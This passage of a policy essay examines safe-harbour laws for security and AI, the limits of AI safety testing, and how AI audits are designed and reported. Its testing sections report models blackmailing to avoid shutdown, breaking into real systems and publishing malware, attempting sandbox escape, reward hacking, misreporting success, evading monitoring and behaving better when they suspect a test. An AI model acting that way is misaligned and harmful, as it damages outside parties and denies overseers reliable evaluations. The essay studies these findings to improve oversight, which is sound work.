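Supporters can reply that a small firm's owner is more likely to have no idea what "reasonable security" means than to have a clever unlisted control in mind, and a list gives her a clear target. Texas adjusts the target to the size of the firm. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Texas Becomes Fifth Safe Harbor State*, firms with fewer than 20 employees have simplified requirements, those with 20 to 99 must use a basic set of the CIS Controls, and larger ones must follow a full framework. The center publishes those controls, so it benefits from the law, but the tiers make sense. Basic controls seem to block many common attacks, as the evidence on Cyber Essentials suggested.

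Curtiss also argues that when criminals attack hospitals, patients sue the hospitals over the stolen data, which may raise the price of care or even force some hospitals to close. She wants a federal law to replace the state ones. A defence shifts more of the loss onto patients whose records were stolen, though patients in general may pay slightly less. Curtiss also thinks hospitals should have to meet minimum standards. The American Hospital Association has opposed mandatory requirements, arguing that they would treat hospitals as if they were at fault for hackers' crimes.

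The strongest reply to DeSantis is that a company still has to prove conformity after a breach, when the other side's lawyers can demand its records and question its staff. Crowell & Moring warn that "paper" compliance won't be enough. In Ohio, the programme only has to conform "reasonably" to the framework, but the company has to "comply" with its own programme, without that qualifier. A company that promised to review user accounts every month and skipped March could fail the second requirement.

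That strictness encourages companies to promise less. A lawyer might advise the company to promise a review every six months instead, because a modest programme is easier to follow perfectly. Vendors have a similar reason to make modest commitments before a SOC 2 examination. Judges could avoid this by forgiving small lapses, but a company that expects to be forgiven has less reason to keep its promises.

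Researchers could use the Texas law to measure whether these rewards work. A firm with 240 employees is much like one with 260, but only the smaller firm can qualify. If the law improves security, breaches should become less common just below the employee limit than just above it. A study would have to account for firms that stay small to keep the protection, and for any difference in how often the two groups detect breaches.

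The speed of attacks is also changing. In *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* (November 2026), Alan Butler, director of the privacy group EPIC, criticises a US Senate proposal to limit major technology firms' liability and states' power to enforce the law against them. He argues that the timing is dangerous because new AI systems are discovering vulnerabilities much faster. Ohio's one-year grace period looks long in those conditions. But a framework that requires prompt security updates doesn't need revising for every new vulnerability, so the delay matters mainly when attackers' methods call for a new kind of control.

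### Defences and presumptions in AI laws

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, applies the idea to AI. It bans certain uses of AI, such as systems intended to encourage self-harm. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or another recognised framework.

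Following the NIST framework is not enough, because the company also has to find the problem. This rewards looking for faults, which makes it a better incentive than Ohio's in one respect. The defence is also narrower than Ohio's. Only the attorney general can sue under the act, so the defence doesn't protect an AI company from an injured person's negligence claim.

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, went further. It gave a company accused of a violation a defence if the company had found and fixed the problem and otherwise complied with NIST's AI framework, the international standard ISO 42001 or an equivalent. This defence too applied only to enforcement by the attorney general. In August 2025, before the act took effect, lawmakers postponed it to the end of June 2026 to allow time for changes, so the defence may no longer exist in its original form.

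Under the EU's AI Act, regulators must instead presume that a high-risk AI system meets the act's requirements if it conforms to a harmonised standard, which is a European standard written at the European Commission's request and listed in the EU's official journal. A regulator can still show that the system falls short, and the presumption applies only as far as the standard covers those requirements. For example, the act requires an appropriate level of accuracy. If a standard covered only how to measure and report accuracy, it would be a mistake to presume that a conforming system was accurate enough.

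The presumption concerns the AI Act and doesn't block claims for damages. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers software and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, gives violation more weight than compliance, much as US common law does. Courts must presume that a product is defective if the victim shows that it broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage they suffered. If the product met the requirements, that is only one factor the court considers.

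Other proposals would let an outside assessor's verdict reduce liability. One version of California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, would have given AI developers a defence to certain injury claims if a private body approved by the state had certified their model. Under Ohio's approach, by contrast, the company has to prove conformity in court after something has gone wrong. A defence based on certification could require the court to accept a judgement an assessor made before the accident. A false pass would then stop victims from recovering their losses, as well as mislead buyers. Developers would also have more reason to look for a lenient assessor, because a pass would be worth more.

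Interest in outside assessment is growing. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal bills, executive action and industry proposals. It also warns that building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to "remains notoriously difficult". This difficulty is a good reason to let courts re-examine an assessor's verdict, at least until someone has measured how often such verdicts are wrong.

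### Frameworks that describe management processes

Many of the listed frameworks describe how a company should manage risk without specifying how secure its systems must be. Ray (2022) argues in *Ohio's Data Protection Act and/as a Process-Based Approach to "Reasonable" Security* that Ohio's act in effect creates a process-based definition of reasonable security. He finds this promising because it gives companies more specific guidance while leaving them flexibility.

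This flexibility reduces the incentive problem. A company that follows a risk-based framework should identify its own worst weaknesses, so it may be able to count the better control as part of its programme. The hypothetical company's dilemma is more realistic under a fixed list of controls.

It can be hard to judge after a breach whether a company adequately followed a process for managing risk. Suppose two lock makers identify the risk that a stranger could use the password-reset page to get a digital key. One fixes the page. The other rates the risk as low, records its reasons, has a manager sign the form and leaves the page alone. Both followed a process for managing risk. If thieves later use the second maker's page to steal employees' data, a court has to decide whether that maker's programme reasonably conformed to the framework.

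If the court examines whether the low rating was sensible, it asks nearly the same question as in an ordinary negligence case, and the defence adds little. If the court simply accepts the signed form, it protects a company that made a bad decision but documented it well. NIST's AI framework raises the same difficulty because it doesn't define how much risk is too much. A developer could measure a serious risk, decide to accept it and still have followed much of the process.

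A statute could require a tested outcome instead. The lock maker might have to show that an independent tester had spent two days trying to get a key through the website without success. This would be easier to check, and the second maker would have failed the test. But the legal protection would be only as sensible as the choice of test, and companies would concentrate on passing it, as scanning vendors may have done with PCI SSC's test sites. Legislators could reduce this risk by limiting the defence to the weaknesses the test covered. The lock maker could then use a test of its website to defend against a claim about the website, but not against a claim about the radio link.

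## What can AI safety tests establish today?

Suppose the hospital wants an AI agent to issue digital keys to its staff. An agent is an AI model that can use software tools and carry out a task over many steps. The developer has a certificate stating that the model never misbehaved in 300 test runs. The hospital needs to know how well those runs predict what the agent will do at work.

### Do the tests measure safety?

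*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and most agents. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. The 29 expert reviewers looked for signs of construct validity, which is how well a test captures an abstract quality, such as reasoning or safety, that nobody can measure directly.

Only 53 percent of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and even a suggestion by the researchers that their design captured users' intentions better counted as evidence. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but experts dispute nearly half of those definitions, including those of harmlessness. A test might count a model as harmless if it refuses to explain how to make a weapon,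 but the hospital's agent could pass that test and still give a key to a stranger.

The review is better evidence about researchers' habits than about safety tests, because only 8 percent of the benchmarks concerned alignment (roughly, whether a model acts as its developers and users intend). It also covers only papers from 2024 or earlier. The percentages are approximate, since two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately.

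### Training to the test

A developer can also make a good test less valid by training its model to pass. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The test put models in fictional dilemmas. In one, older Claude models sometimes blackmailed a man over his affair to avoid being shut down.

The obvious remedy was to train the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which it behaved well. The researchers compared this with several less direct methods:

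| Training material | Result on the dilemmas | Result on separate audits |
|---|---|---|
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and reasons for it | Misbehaviour fell from 22% to about 1% | No reduction in misbehaviour |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | About the same, with a twenty-eighth as much text | Best of the models compared |
| Documents about Claude's intended character, and stories about AIs behaving well | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% | Improved |
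| Ordinary safety training with unused tools added | Slightly faster improvement | Not reported |

The first row shows the pattern that should worry a certifier. Before the training, a buyer could have seen the problem in the model's 22 percent failure rate. The training greatly improved the score but did not remove the problem, so the same test then gave a buyer almost no sign of it.

Training models to pass a specific safety test raises the share of unsafe models that pass it. If unsafe models pass as often as safe ones, by Bayes' rule a pass should not change the buyer's confidence that a model is safe.

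Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it sold, on dilemmas similar to those in a blackmail test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But it misbehaved much more often than later models did in situations far from its training.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give a simple example of training going wrong like this. Researchers rewarded an AI player for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The player learned to run to the right rather than look for the coin, and nobody could have told the difference without moving the coin.

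Training on advice to users may have worked better because it taught the model reasons that apply in many situations. But a certifier who saw only the test score couldn't tell a model trained this way from one trained on near-copies of the test. The researchers also used the dilemmas to choose between methods, which is a mild form of training to the test. The separate audits are therefore more convincing evidence, although Anthropic ran those too.

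### A test that was on the real internet

Even if nobody has trained a model to pass a particular test, the model may face conditions that the testers didn't intend. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model's task was to hack a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but it did have access because the outside partner that built the tests had misconfigured them.

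In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a login leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

Anthropic's audits before release had not shown that any model would behave this badly. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real. The tests did not cover this situation, just as the door-lock certificate did not cover the website. Anthropic has since added such an exercise to its tests and thinks other gaps probably remain.

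It was also hard to work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. The September assessment withdrew that explanation. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

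A model's instructions can change a test's result as much as its surroundings can. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It acted against the company in about 69 percent of replays. A banner on the company's system stating that access was not permitted cut this to 23 percent, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. A tester who included that note would have passed a model that usually fails without it.

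Anthropic had also switched off the filters that block hacking in its public products, as is normal for these tests. It found that the filters would have stopped the three incidents it studied closely. Customers whose products include the filters may therefore be safer than the test suggests, but a pass with the filters on would be little evidence of how the model behaves without them.

An agent's behavior can also depend on other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when alone cheated 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A certificate for one agent working alone would therefore be a poor guide if the hospital used a team of agents.

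A certificate for an AI model needs to specify the version, tools, instructions, filters and number of agents tested, because a pass applies only to that combination. The developer may replace the model a few weeks later.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10 percent of the tasks it believes are real and in none that it suspects are tests. If it recognises nine tests in ten, testers will see it misbehave in 1 percent of tasks, while a hospital that uses the agent will see it misbehave in 10 percent.

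Anthropic warns that models may recognise evaluations and behave better in them. Being watched seems to affect how models behave. After the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. Anthropic built a simulated version of the hacking exercise and ran each model in it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software, in 82 percent of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 percent. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning correctly described the situation as at least partly fake. These models might have held back if they had thought real people could get hurt.

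Relying on that would be unwise, because two of the models in the real incidents called the real internet a simulation. Anthropic suggests that models may tend to conclude this because so much of their training takes place in simulations. A model's reasoning is also an imperfect record of what causes its behaviour.

Testers are trying to make their simulations harder for models to recognize. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes changes to Petri, its automated auditing tool, that make test scenarios more realistic. One difficulty is that another AI model writes the messages that are supposed to come from humans, and they can sound machine-written. Until testers can show that a model treats the test like ordinary work, a pass is evidence of how the model behaves when it may know that someone is checking.

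### Do repeated tests agree?

Anthropic tested two versions of Mythos 5 before release. The second version, which had skipped some of the alignment training, did slightly worse. But the difference was no larger than the usual variation between runs, and employees found the second version more useful, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks skipping that training was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's bad behaviour. The test result was in the right direction, but it was too noisy for anyone to be sure. Many benchmarks don't report how noisy they are. Only 16 percent of those in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

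Different tests of similar behaviour can disagree as well. After the incidents, Anthropic also measured how often models tried to get out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that they were supposed to stay in:

| Claude model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
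| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that if several tests measure the same trait, their scores should tend to rise and fall together, which is called convergent validity. Here, Spearman's rank correlation between the two columns is zero. Mythos 5.1 had a perfect record on the sandbox test but did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking runs.

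Eight models are too few to show that the tests are unrelated, and the small differences may be due to chance. With 150 runs, for example, Opus 5's 31 percent is uncertain by about seven points either way, so the model can't be ranked against Mythos 5.1. Even so, a certifier shouldn't use either test alone to declare that a model isn't reckless.

Counts of cheating vary even more. Agents often reward hack, meaning they get credit for a task without doing it as intended. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 22 models on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, and found that 37.1 percent of passes involved cheating. The models passed 41.5 percent of the time, but only 26.1 percent of the time without cheating. Two earlier audits found cheating in 0.3 percent of Cybench records and 3.4 percent of successful ones.

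The audits covered different models, and one of them also counted failed attempts, so this isn't a clean test of reliability. Still, some of the gap could be cheating the earlier audits missed. NIST warned that its figures included only the cases its tool had detected, and that the tool could miss some. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that AI judges were very good at spotting unambiguous cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) treats both human and AI judges as potentially unreliable, and instead builds opportunities to cheat into the tasks so that software can record when a model takes one. That should make the count more reliable, but only for the kinds of cheating the designers thought of.

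Cheating on AI evaluations is widespread. The UK's AI Security Institute found it in all of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight recurring flaws that let agents score points on benchmarks without doing the work.

Cheating on a test doesn't always lead to false assurance. If the test measures whether a model can hack a bank, a model that cheats will look more dangerous than it is, which errs on the side of caution. Refusals are more worrying, because a model that declines to attempt the task could get a low score and still have the skill. OpenAI lists both refusals and reward hacking among the effects that can invalidate an evaluation.

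### Cheating rates from 0.8 to 62.8 percent

Despite these problems, tests can reveal large differences between models. The security company Gray Swan runs its own tests of many developers' models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* describes a reward-hacking test that covers 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using and didn't report it.

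A gap that large is very unlikely to be noise. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private, so developers can't easily train on them. A company choosing between these two models for similar work has good reason to prefer Astra.

The exact percentages don't carry over to other work as easily, because each model's score is an average over 25 scenarios. A score of 4 percent could mean that a model cheats 4 percent of the time in every scenario, or that it always cheats in one and never in the rest. If the hospital's work resembled that one scenario, its agent would cheat constantly.

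*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. Agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2 percent of sessions and severely evaded monitoring in a similar share. These rates are nearer the low end of Gray Swan's range, but the two projects counted different things, so Zhang's results neither confirm nor contradict Gray Swan's.

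It's also unclear how much cheating on small tasks reveals about behaviour when more is at stake. The headline of Cawley (2026) quotes one view: *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. An Anthropic experiment gives this view some support. Anthropic simulated a simplified version of a July 2026 attack in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained in environments that encourage cheating carried out the simulated attack in 38 percent of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did.

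The experiment suggests that learning to cheat can lead to much worse behaviour, but it doesn't show that a model with a low cheating score is safe when the stakes are high. Mythos 5, one of the eight models that never attacked the simulated Hugging Face, had already broken into a real company's database.

Developers sometimes act on bad results. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it better isolated its training systems, expanded monitoring, and strengthened its alignment training and thresholds. It held back some larger runs for longer. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff start using it.

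Shelving a model is expensive, so OpenAI's decision to shelve this one is good evidence that its tests can fail a model and that the company takes failures seriously. Buyers of certificates rarely see this much evidence. The decision doesn't show how many bad models pass, because a test that caught only the worst tenth of bad models could have caught this one.

### Finding a fault and ruling one out

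A single successful test attempt can show that a model has a dangerous capability, provided the model didn't cheat. Showing that it lacks the capability is much harder, because a model may fail at a task it can do if it refuses, lacks a tool, or needs better instructions. OpenAI faced this problem in August 2026 with Astra, then an upcoming model. After internal tests, it said that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Acting without proof of danger was sensible, because the tests couldn't prove that the model was safe.

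One run in which the agent gives a key to a stranger shows that this can happen, but it takes many clean runs to show that it is rare. The hospital's certificate reports no misbehaviour in 300 runs, but a model that misbehaves 1 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of achieving the same result. If the agent issues 2,000 keys a month, a 1 percent failure rate would mean 20 bad ones. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the developer would need about 30,000 clean runs. These figures hold only if the runs are independent and resemble the hospital's work. If the developer repeated ten scenarios 30 times each, the certificate is much weaker evidence than one based on 300 independent runs.

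Past faults are also hard to find. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 test records and missed a set of records that included the fourth break-in. The second covered about 481 million and found the four known incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four is a useful check, since a search that detects only half of such incidents would have about a 6 percent chance of doing so. But the searchers already knew what those four looked like, and the search might have missed an incident that looked different.

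Tests with deliberately planted faults can measure how often auditors miss them. In January 2026, Anthropic tested its pre-release audits on models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company openly, and reported that the audits can catch them. A model that hid its sabotage would be harder to catch, and this result doesn't show how often the audits would miss one.

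## How should AI audits be designed and reported so that readers are not misled?

By 31 December 2026, six of the largest AI companies are due to have hired outside auditors to check their safety controls. However, Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. The accuracy of the audits will depend partly on how companies choose and pay their auditors. The way auditors report their findings will also affect whether readers trust the results too much.

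### Four current arrangements

The December deadline comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX joined in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and a board committee that makes sure problems are fixed. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it morally binding.

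The companies agreed the dates in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

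The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Companies must hire them at least a month before the standards for what they will check are due, so an auditor might help write those standards and then judge the company against them.

The other arrangements differ in what they cover and what outsiders can see:

| Arrangement | What the assessor examines | What reaches readers | What a reader could wrongly infer |
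|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Whether the company's controls work | The auditor reports to a board committee | The models passed a safety test |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and how it builds them | METR's reports, without what Anthropic redacts | METR approved the models |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | A scope agreed with each assessor | Each assessor's findings, without confidential information and possibly after a delay | The four together covered everything |
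| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | How an organisation manages its AI | A certificate stating its scope, but usually not the audit report | The organisation's AI is safe |

The White House has already made the accord's scope unclear. Its statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes the auditor's job as "to monitor model safety", but under the accord the auditor assesses the company's controls. Those controls could work as the company intended and still miss a dangerous model.

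METR's arrangement gives it the most access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have company equipment and desks at Anthropic. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require redactions.

OpenAI announced its own scheme in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

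ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for managing AI. It covers, for example, who is responsible for a system and how the organisation assesses its risks. A certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly surveillance audits, and can cover a single product or department. As with NIST's AI framework, a developer could accept a serious risk and still conform.

Under the accord and ISO/IEC 42001, the company being assessed hires its own assessor, as merchants do with card scanners. METR, by contrast, has said it takes no funding from frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out a rule that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

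Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Curi reports that a lead investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, though METR says he joined after the investigation ended.

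Embedding could make these ties closer. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who go to staff drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise their new friends. But he also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, and an auditor who visits once a year would get much less of that access. The sensible response to METR's closeness is to have somebody else repeat some of its work. Ending its access would make its reports less informative without guaranteeing that a replacement would be more honest.

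Models may also behave unusually well for embedded evaluators. Krywko describes research by Transluce in which models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI lab employee. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator working from a company account could easily look like an employee.

### When the evidence is redacted

In a report published in August 2026, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been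 more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement was accurate but gave readers a poor idea of how close the company was to the threshold, much as a bare pass doesn't show whether a product passed easily or only just. An assessor who can see the private figures and publish a correction is therefore valuable.

That value depends on what the assessor can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

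METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four developers, states at the top that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where it notes otherwise. Readers can therefore check more of its reasoning themselves than they can with the October assessment, where they have to rely more on METR's judgement. Both reports put these notices first, so readers can tell right away how much they have to take on trust.

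Lilian Edwards, a law professor, told Krywko that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. But unfavourable findings are often commercially sensitive too, so the company and its assessor can disagree in good faith about the reason for a redaction. An outside referee who could read the disputed passage would help more than a promise from the company.

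### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to make auditors more accurate comes from audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Certain plants there had to hire an auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested an alternative in a two-year experiment, which they published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They took 473 plants and randomly selected about half for a new system, which changed several things at once:

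- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a plant could not reward a good report.
- Independent technical staff went back to some plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

The other plants kept the old system. Their auditors reported that 7 percent of them broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, whereas carelessness would have produced readings that were too high as well as too low. The auditors were apparently writing down whatever number would let the plant pass.

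Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding auditors who were more honest.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. If pollution followed a bell curve, a fall of that size would take a plant from the middle of the rankings to cleaner than about 58 percent of plants. The change is modest, but studies rarely measure whether better audits reduce the harm itself.

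Because the researchers made all the changes at once, their main comparison can't show which change produced the effect. Random assignment might achieve little without the repeat measurements, for example. An AI company that paid its auditor through a central fund but still chose the auditor could not cite the experiment as evidence for that arrangement.

There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect in AI. A technician can measure a chimney's emissions fairly accurately with a probe, whereas AI testers often disagree about what to measure. Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants that broke the limits, which gave the dirtiest ones a reason to clean up, but the accord provides no such penalty.

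Even so, AI companies could copy most of the design. The six companies in the accord could pay into a fund, and a body independent of them could assign each one an auditor from a list of qualified firms. A different team could then repeat a random sample of the tests. The main drawback is that an auditor who moves to another company every year would have to keep learning how a new one works. One compromise would be to leave embedded teams in place and randomly assign only the testers who repeat their work.

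### Measuring how much assessors miss

The repeat measurements in Gujarat worked because somebody knew the right answer. Planted-fault tests allow AI audits to be checked against a known answer too. A separate team trains or configures copies of a model to misbehave in known ways, mixes them with ordinary copies, and counts how many of the faulty copies the auditors catch.

The card-scanner study shows how much a test like this can reveal. However, vendors who knew PCI SSC's test sites may have tuned their scanners to those sites. The team planting faults in AI models would therefore need to keep inventing new faults and keep them secret. It would also need to include faults that the model tries to hide.

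Twenty planted faults are usually enough to tell a good auditor from a mediocre one. An auditor who catches 90 percent of faults has about an 87 percent chance of finding at least 17 of the 20, compared with about 11 percent for an auditor who catches 70 percent. With only five faults, the weaker auditor would often match or beat the better one by chance.

Auditors should publish the share of planted faults they detect, since buyers can't otherwise work out how much a clean report means. No experiment has shown that professional buyers would use such figures, but publishing them would also give firms with poor detection rates a reason to improve or leave the market. Each figure would need a warning that it applies only to faults like the planted ones.

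Accreditation can't replace testing auditors with planted faults. In the *Fortune* article *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality review, with accreditation as one more way to verify competence. These steps would probably keep out the worst firms. But an accredited auditor could follow every procedure and still miss half the faults, and nobody would know without such a test.

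### Scope, expiry and retesting

Assessors often state the scope of their work clearly but readers miss it, as happens with SOC 2 reports and Common Criteria certificates. Desai warns that customers might mistake narrow findings about an AI system for a broader endorsement. The simplest remedy is for the first page to state, next to the result and in words a customer would use, what the assessor did not test. Nobody seems to have tested whether this changes what professional buyers believe, so researchers should do that before a regulator settles on a format.

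Clear reporting doesn't make up for an audit scope that is too narrow. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to cover too little to change employers' behavior much.

An expiry date helps with products that wear out, like police vests, but AI systems mostly change because somebody updates them. Desai describes a joint offering by the AICPA and the company AIUC that adds technical tests of AI agents to a SOC 2 examination and repeats them every quarter. Quarterly testing is much better than a yearly audit. But if a company replaces its model every four weeks, each test's results will apply to the current version for at most four of the quarter's thirteen weeks.

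A result should therefore also lapse when the developer changes the model, its instructions, its filters or its tools. But a developer might then delay a safety fix to keep a valid report. Common Criteria already forces product owners to choose between patching a product and keeping its certificate valid. To avoid such delays, the auditor could rerun the automated tests within a day or two of a safety fix and mark the result as provisional until the full retest.

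METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, then an *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that took account of planned changes to the report. It promised another update if the final version differed in ways that affected its opinions. METR also tried to mark each place in the updated review where it relied on evidence that the public can't see.

### Incident reports

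An incident report can expose a fault that every test missed. For example, Anthropic added a new hacking exercise to its audits only after its models had broken into real companies.

Much AI incident reporting still depends on goodwill. Curi reports that OpenAI identified six new incidents and then, in September 2026, published a voluntary framework for reporting incidents, with outside auditors involved in more complex cases. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, welcomed such steps but told Curi that goodwill isn't enough.

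The number of reported incidents is a poor way to rank companies because, as with data breaches, the companies that search hardest will find the most. Regulators should use the reports mainly to improve the tests, and should penalise companies more heavily for hiding incidents than for having them.

### A model statement

An auditor who reports findings instead of a pass gives the reader something to act on. Here is a statement for KeyClerk, an invented AI agent that issues digital door keys to hospital staff:

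| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| What the laboratory tested | KeyClerk 2.1 with the maker's standard instructions, filters and tools, one agent working alone, 2 to 20 November 2026 |
| What it found | The agent gave keys to 3 of 200 simulated people who had no right to one. All three claimed an emergency. For similar requests, the true rate is probably between 0.3 and 4.3 percent. |
| What it did not test | The maker's website, the locks, several agents working together, or requests in languages other than English |
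| How often the test misses known faults | A separate team planted 20 faults in copies of the agent. The laboratory found 14 and missed 6, of which 5 appeared only in long conversations. |
| Who paid and what is missing | A hospital association chose and paid the laboratory. The maker redacted two passages, and neither affects the findings. |
| When the result lapses | 20 May 2027, or as soon as the maker changes the model, instructions, filters or tools |
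| What this statement is | A record of findings, not a certificate that KeyClerk is safe |

If a hospital gets 40 requests a month from people who shouldn't have keys, KeyClerk would wrongly issue about seven keys a year at the measured rate and about 21 at the top of the range. The hospital could decide that this is too many, or it could have a guard approve every emergency request, which would have stopped all three failures in the test. It would not have known to add the guard from a certificate marked only "pass".

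Given the row on missed faults, the hospital should be especially cautious about long conversations. The overall detection rate was 70 percent, but with only 20 planted faults the true figure could be anywhere from about 46 to 88 percent. As with the card scanners, this rate also isn't the share of unsafe products that the test would catch.

A maker might reasonably refuse to publish a finding that its product gave keys to three strangers if its competitors can display a badge instead. Findings are therefore more likely to replace pass marks if a regulator or a large group of buyers requires every maker to report in the same format.

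### Certify now or wait?

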